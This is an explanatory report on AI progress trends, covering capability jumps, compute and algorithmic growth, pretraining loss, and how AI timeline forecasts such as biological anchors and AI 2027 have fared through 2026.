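At 0.1% a year, a given AI trend has about a 2% chance of a large jump over 20 years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also considers the default chance quite low. It finds the arguments that human-level AI would be an exception unconvincing, though it doesn't rule them out.

However, a yearly rate may be the wrong figure for a field that moves quickly. The share of progress that comes from jumps is more relevant to whether AI will reach a particular level of ability in a jump. AI Impacts' figure of 14% is probably too high, because the group chose trends likely to contain jumps. If only 10% of technologies have a large jump, and such a jump accounts for 38% of a technology's progress, the chance that AI will reach that level in a jump is about 4%.

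Sempere raised the estimates for AI to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point, at perhaps 2% a year if one occurs. Sempere admits that this adjustment was not principled, and made it partly because OpenAI's GPT-3 might have been a jump for language models. Commenters answered that GPT-3 had followed a known trend and was better because OpenAI had spent more on it. The largest known projects cost about $100 million, and one commenter calculated that even a secret $1 trillion project would have put AI spending less than four years ahead of its trend at the time.

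Improvements in AI hardware are also small by this standard. The fourfold gain in 16-bit speed from Tensor Cores equalled only about three years of progress at the typical rate for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, 62% a year.

People who expect AI to improve suddenly sometimes compare it to nuclear weapons. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this analogy is about how a single pile of nuclear fuel goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as someone adds more, not about the leap in explosive power. The history of explosives is therefore little help in judging whether an AI system could improve itself in a similar way.

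### Have AI capabilities jumped?

Researchers have since looked for sudden changes in AI capabilities themselves. This is difficult because most tests are either too easy or too hard to compare models several years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests and 179 models on one scale, using the equation

score = σ(α (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model as capable as the test is difficult scores 50%. Because many models took several of the tests, the equation can link old, easy tests to new, hard ones.

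Ho and colleagues then fitted two straight lines to the scores of the best models, choosing the meeting point that best fit the data. Progress was 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. On artificial data with no acceleration, the same procedure wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average, so they recommend it only as a first warning.

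Later work supports the finding. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted data they had not been fitted to. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from using one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. This resembles the pattern in AI Impacts' data, where jumps often come with faster growth.

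The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that gives models only five attempts, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

The jump was small when measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts progress on its capabilities index at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached 142.3 in December 2024, 5.9 points more than o1-mini had three months earlier. At the old rate, that gain would have taken almost nine months, so o1 was about half a year early, though both scores have margins of error of several points.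 A discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense would take a gain of about 80 points, or ten years of progress at the old rate. That is more than the difference between Dolly 2.0, a weak open model from April 2023, and GPT-5.

The change in the rate of progress matters more. After two years of improving by 15 points a year instead of 8, models are 14 points ahead of the old trend, which is equal to 21 months of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' method would not count this as a discontinuity, because no single model was far ahead of the one before.

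*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* doubts that the acceleration is well established. The index rose faster in 2024, and so did the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by the AI evaluation group METR. But both measures could share the same error, in which case their agreement would add little evidence.

For a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the answer still depends heavily on the metric. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend. *How good is Mythos?* pooled a different set of cybersecurity evaluations and found it a median of three weeks ahead. On general ability, *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that Anthropic made about half a year's progress in two months, which may have been a temporary boost or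 the start of a faster trend. Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.7 was back on the old trend, but it was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its results don't show how fast the company's best models were improving.

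## How are these data turned into forecasts of AI, and how have the forecasts fared?

If the largest buyers' capital spending keeps growing about 1.7-fold a year and price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, the amount of computation they buy annually will grow about 2.5-fold a year, or 16-fold in three years. If spending stayed flat while chips kept improving at the same rate, it would grow only 3.3-fold in three years.

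To get from there to a date, a forecaster has to assume how much computation some ability requires. If the requirement is R times today's level, and computation grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is

years = ln R / ln g

Better algorithms make AI progress faster than growth in computing power alone would, so many models forecast effective compute, which also counts algorithmic progress. The table shows how long a hundredfold increase takes with and without algorithmic progress, using Genewein and colleagues' figure of a threefold gain per year.

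| Growth in spending | Growth in price-performance | Gain in computation after three years | Years to a hundredfold gain | With threefold better algorithms each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 49% | 16-fold | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 70% | 30% | 11-fold | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| 23% (as fast as the buyers' cash flow) | 49% | 6-fold | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| None | 49% | 3.3-fold | 11.5 | 3.1 |

An end to spending growth delays the hundredfold gain by more than six years without better algorithms, and by about ten months if algorithms keep improving at the same rate. Forecasters disagree more about whether algorithms would keep improving at that rate once budgets stop growing than about the price of chips.

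The forecast date also depends heavily on the assumed requirement, R. In the first row, a tenfold error in R moves the date by two and a half years if algorithms don't improve, and by a little over one year if they do.

### A trend nobody could afford

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* found that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years because start-ups were designing new AI chips, and because the largest runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

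Ryan Carey replied two months later in *Interpreting AI Compute Trends*, published by AI Impacts. Computation in the largest runs was growing more than tenfold a year, but on AI Impacts' figures its price fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. Nearly all of the growth therefore had to come from higher spending, and the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey concluded that the economy could sustain this for at most another 3.5 to 10 years, depending on how much of its output a country would spend on one experiment.

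The trend ended long before it reached that limit. GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly twice as much as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. On OpenAI's trend, it would have taken more than 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. By July 2025, the trend would have reached 2.4 × 10^31 FLOP, but Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, or 48,000 times less. Between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, the computation used in the largest training runs doubled about every eight months.

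Carey was right that the pace couldn't last. But affordability sets only the latest date at which a trend can end, so a forecaster who treats that date as the expected one will predict too much growth. OpenAI had also fitted its line to six years in which researchers were making a one-time move from a couple of graphics cards to large clusters.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on biological anchors, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used biology to estimate the computation needed to train such AI. If a human brain does 10^15 operations a second, thirty years of learning take about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra estimated that all nervous systems over the course of evolution performed about 10^41 FLOP. Cotra weighted six such anchors, most of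 which lie between these two figures.

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years. Cotra also assumed that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double roughly every two years until it reached about 1% of the output of the largest economy.

These assumptions put the largest run of 2025 at 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26. Grok 4 cost about $490 million in depreciation and electricity, or $700 million at rental prices (see the section on training costs). xAI therefore spent less than Cotra expected, but each dollar bought around twice as much computation as expected, and the two errors offset each other. Both assumptions were still close, and a five-year forecast of computation that is within a factor of two is very good by Farmer and Lafond's error formula.

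Cotra's assumption about algorithms was much further off. The report assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three later estimates of the halving time: eight months (Epoch AI), six months (Dario Amodei) and seven and a half months (*The Price of Progress*). These don't measure quite the same thing, since Epoch AI's estimate is about training models and the one from *The Price of Progress* is about the cost of running them. Even the slowest estimate implies that algorithms improved about 180-fold in five years, compared with only 3- to 6-fold under Cotra's assumption. At the report's growth rates, that gap alone equals about four years of progress.

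Cotra's median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2040 in 2022, mainly because AI that could automate research and development seemed to be enough, and easier to achieve. Hardware prices had little to do with the revision. The possible computing requirements spanned 17 orders of magnitude, a range that computation growing 2.5-fold a year would take about 43 years to cover, so better chip price data could not have narrowed the forecast much.

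### When AI speeds up its own inputs

Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's approach but treated progress in hardware and algorithms as the result of research effort, rather than as trends that continue by themselves. In the model, AI gradually takes over part of that research, and investors sharply increase their spending once AI has proved economically valuable. Davidson assumed that training AI able to do all cognitive work would take about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that training AI able to do a fifth of that work would take 10,000 times less.

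At the effective growth rate in the first row of the table above (7.6-fold a year), developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in four and a half years. Davidson's median was about three years, because he expected AI to speed up research along the way. Nobody can check that figure yet. Investment did jump, with chip spending tripling in 2024, but chip price-performance has stayed within the range of its older trends, so there is no sign yet that AI has sped up hardware improvement.

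### AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes AI systems automating AI research during 2027. Romeo Dean's compute forecast for the scenario projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. This growth is the product of a 1.65-fold yearly increase from making more chips and a 1.35-fold yearly increase from making better ones. Each leading company's computing power is projected to grow faster, at 3.4-fold a year, because its share of the total rises.

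So far this has been slightly too low. Dean's growth rate implies 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted about 20 million sold. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will reach about 137 million by the end of 2027. OpenAI's own computing power has grown roughly fourfold a year. (The two counts may not define an H100-equivalent in exactly the same way.)

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also scored their scenario's other predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They calculated a pace for each, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario. Compute growth was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. They doubted that any leading company had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025. In the scenario, the leading company's public model of late 2025 was trained with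 10^27 FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Overall pace of the quantitative predictions | 1 | about 0.65 |

Computing power grew as predicted in 2025, but overall progress was only about two-thirds as fast as predicted, so most of the error came from what developers got out of their chips. The estimate of overall progress was later raised to about 0.75 times the predicted pace, and in August 2026 to between 0.7 and 0.9 times.

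How progress in task length compares with the forecast depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR measures the length of programming task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' April 2025 forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

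The group's forecasts changed a lot in 2026, for reasons that had almost nothing to do with hardware. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They attribute the change to a revised version of METR's test, results from new models, a faster estimated growth rate for task length, and a lower estimate of the task length required.

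In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a method with no hardware term in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They define uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assume that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median was earlier, November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030.

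This method is simple, but its inputs are weak. A METR experiment found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4. If the doubling time stayed the same, starting from an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 would add almost a year to the forecast.

Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI can complete much longer tasks on tests than in real work. Naam compares the *AI 2027* scenario with OpenAI's and Google's published figures on how their own staff use AI. The task lengths at which AI succeeds 80% of the time were 111 and 114 times as long in the scenario as in the companies' figures. Estimates based on METR's test and Epoch AI's capabilities index were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. If Naam is right, forecasts that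 base their requirement for automation on test results would expect automation too early, even if they predict computing power well.

### What if computing slows down?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, from 2025, asks what would happen to task length if computing grew more slowly. Its central assumption is that better algorithms come out of experiments, which need computing too. In simplified form,

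growth in task length = a × (growth in computation + growth in algorithms)

growth in algorithms = b × growth in computation

where growth is measured on a logarithmic scale. Substituting the second line into the first makes growth in task length proportional to growth in computation. If the growth rate of computation halves, task length takes twice as long to double.

The paper applies this to OpenAI's projections, in which growth in the company's computing slows. Models would then reach month-long tasks, at 80% reliability, seven years later than if the trend simply continued.

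Lifland and Kokotajlo also allow for slower growth in training computation and in the number of researchers, but find a much shorter delay. At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Adding the slowdown moves this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, a delay of a year at most. The two results differ mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo expect AI to take over AI research, which the first model rules out.

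Neither forecast has been tested, because there has been no slowdown. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026, and the largest buyers raised their planned capital spending during the year.

| Forecast | What it assumed or predicted | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Computation in the largest runs doubles every 3.4 months | Doubled about every 8 months |
| Carey, 2018 | That trend must end within 3.5 to 10 years | It had ended by 2020 |
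| Cotra, 2020: chips | Price-performance doubles every 2.5 years | Every 1.7 to 2.5 years |
| Cotra, 2020: spending | Largest run costs $1 billion in 2025 | About $0.5–0.7 billion |
| Cotra, 2020: algorithms | Computation needed halves every 2–3 years | Every 6–8 months |
| Davidson, 2023 | About three years from 20% to full automation of cognitive work | Too early to score |
| *AI 2027*: computing stock | 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | About 20 million sold |
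| *AI 2027*: largest run in 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | About 5 × 10^26 |
| *Compute Slowdowns*, 2025 | Growth in computing slows before 2030 | No slowdown by late 2026 |

Since 2020, forecasters have usually predicted computing power to within a factor of two over periods of one to five years. They have predicted progress in algorithms less accurately, and nobody has shown that they can predict how much computation a new ability will take. The record is short, though, and covers years in which spending rose almost continuously.

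### What a unit of computation yields

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) compared the year's progress with an earlier argument that it might be very fast. Developers had completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's and had greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes on practice tasks. The length of task that models could complete had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer record. The large increase in computation had produced a modest speedup, perhaps 50% over the historical rate, with no large jump.

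The algorithmic factor is hard to measure because it combines several things. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated two of them by training small models on every combination of yearly model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP of compute, the newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and the newer designs 3.7-fold.

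If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The usual estimate of threefold a year would give more than 700-fold over the same period. Part of the gap may be due to companies' private methods and data, which Patel and Han could not use. Scale may also account for part of it, since Grok 4's training run was 50 million times as large as Patel and Han's.

Some algorithms help mainly in large training runs. Tom Davidson gives a made-up example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026). A design that splits a network into specialised parts might save 10% at 10^20 FLOP and make training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A company whose training runs stopped growing before 10^25 FLOP would not get the fourfold gain. The bottom row of the last column in this section's first table would then be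 too optimistic, because that column assumes threefold better algorithms regardless of spending. Davidson thinks the effect is small because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, at close to their current scale, but the companies haven't published the data needed to check this.

### OpenAI's loss fell seven times faster

In November 2026 OpenAI released the most direct evidence so far on how fast its base models improve. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI companies should track "log-perplexity", also called pretraining loss, and use it to agree on safety standards. The measure depends only on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. To calculate it, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results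 (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. Converted from logarithms, these losses mean that the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

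Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on the method used to fit the trend.

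The loss also fell less evenly than the first line shows. It fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, as much as the line falls in more than three and a half years. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss then differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. It began to fall steadily again with GPT-5.3. The multiple of seven therefore compares 2026 with a period when the loss was mostly flat.

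A sevenfold change is very large by the usual rule for how loss responds to computation, which has the form

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is effective compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, and A and α are constants. If C grows by the same factor each year, the removable part shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the loss falls by less and less. For it to fall seven times as fast, the growth rate of effective compute would have to rise more than sevenfold on a logarithmic scale. If effective compute had been growing 7.5-fold a year, it would now have to grow more than a millionfold a year. OpenAI can't have done that. Either the effective compute in its pretraining had been growing far more slowly than 7.5-fold, or something else about the models or the measurement changed.

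The LessWrong user gw makes the first case in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas, and then used chips it had already acquired to train several larger models in a row. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra would fit this account, since outsiders think such training runs take three to four months. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

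The way the loss is measured could also affect the curve's shape. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one makes longer tokens, the same text contains fewer of them and each is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even for an equally good model. Without a correction, progress after GPT-4 would look smaller than it was. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small. Because the sample is all code, a company could also lower this loss by training on more code, without making its models better at anything else.

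Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If the recent models fell on the same curve as the earlier ones on that chart, extra computation would explain the whole drop.

### Loss and ability come apart

The two main indices of AI ability, from Epoch AI and METR, show no break in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as intermediate reasoning steps. Improving at this can raise test scores even when the loss hardly changes. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports.

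Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, released in 2024 and 2025, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If these scores are on Epoch AI's index, the 22-point gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the rate since April 2024.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point on behalf of Anthropic, while calling loss an excellent research tool. Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so their loss levels aren't comparable.

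This makes computation a less reliable guide to ability for forecasters. From GPT-4o to o3, ability rose with almost no change in loss. In 2026, loss dropped sharply, but the indices only stayed on trend. A model that forecasts ability by converting training FLOP into loss, and loss into ability, would have been wrong both times.

### Do chips still set the pace?

The strongest evidence that something other than hardware now drives progress comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it. Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as in the previous twelve months, as measured by an internal version of Epoch AI's index. The investigators concluded that AI doing AI research was probably by far the main reason that the faster pace was continuing.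 (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.)

Cotra works out how much AI must be helping. If growth in computation doesn't speed up, all of the acceleration in effective compute has to come from better algorithms. With computation growing 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold. Doubling that rate on a logarithmic scale means 56-fold growth a year. Since computation still grows only 2.5-fold, algorithms must improve 22-fold a year, which is 2.8 times their old rate on the same scale. Cotra's own range is two to three times.

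Researchers also need computing for experiments. If progress depends on the square root of labour and the square root of experiments, labour must become about eight times as productive for algorithms to improve 2.8 times as fast. Cotra estimates that the required increase is four to nine times, and perhaps ten once the easiest discoveries are gone. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

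This argument would fail if Anthropic's computing had also grown faster. Josh You estimates that the company's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year since 2023. Part of the latest rise paid for higher rental prices. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that labour sped up but growth in computing did not, and takes this as evidence against economists who expected a shortage of computing to cancel out the benefit of automated research.

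It also surprised people who had expected fast progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's findings that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its past rate, five months sooner than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the probability of this below 4%. These forecasters all now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Even the versions of their forecast that simply extend the recent rate mostly give 2027 or 2028. Growth in chip spending over that period would make little difference to these forecasts.

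METR removed much of its evidence from the public version, including most of what the investigators found most informative and their reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up. The investigators also said they would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to AI research assistants, which weren't good enough at the time. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's doubling was the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing, so on this view hardware could still determine how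 fast AI progresses.

gw's account of OpenAI's loss points the same way, since it has chips accumulating first and results appearing once researchers learn to use them. On either account, computing determines how far progress can go, with a delay of a year or two that forecasters who simply match dates would miss.

AI systems that do research also need chips, so a company that replaces human researchers with them has to divide its computing between running those systems, running their experiments and serving paying customers. Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing for experiments will slow progress later on, and considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable. Even without one, Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast.

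For forecasts that end in 2027 or 2028, whether price-performance grows by 30% or 49% matters much less than what explains Anthropic's speed-up. Hardware matters more for the 2030s, because a lasting slowdown in computing would also limit the experiments and AI labour that algorithmic progress depends on.

Results from 2027 should help show which explanation is right. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance is the cause and builds on itself, the line should bend upwards again, even if Anthropic's computing power grows no faster than before.
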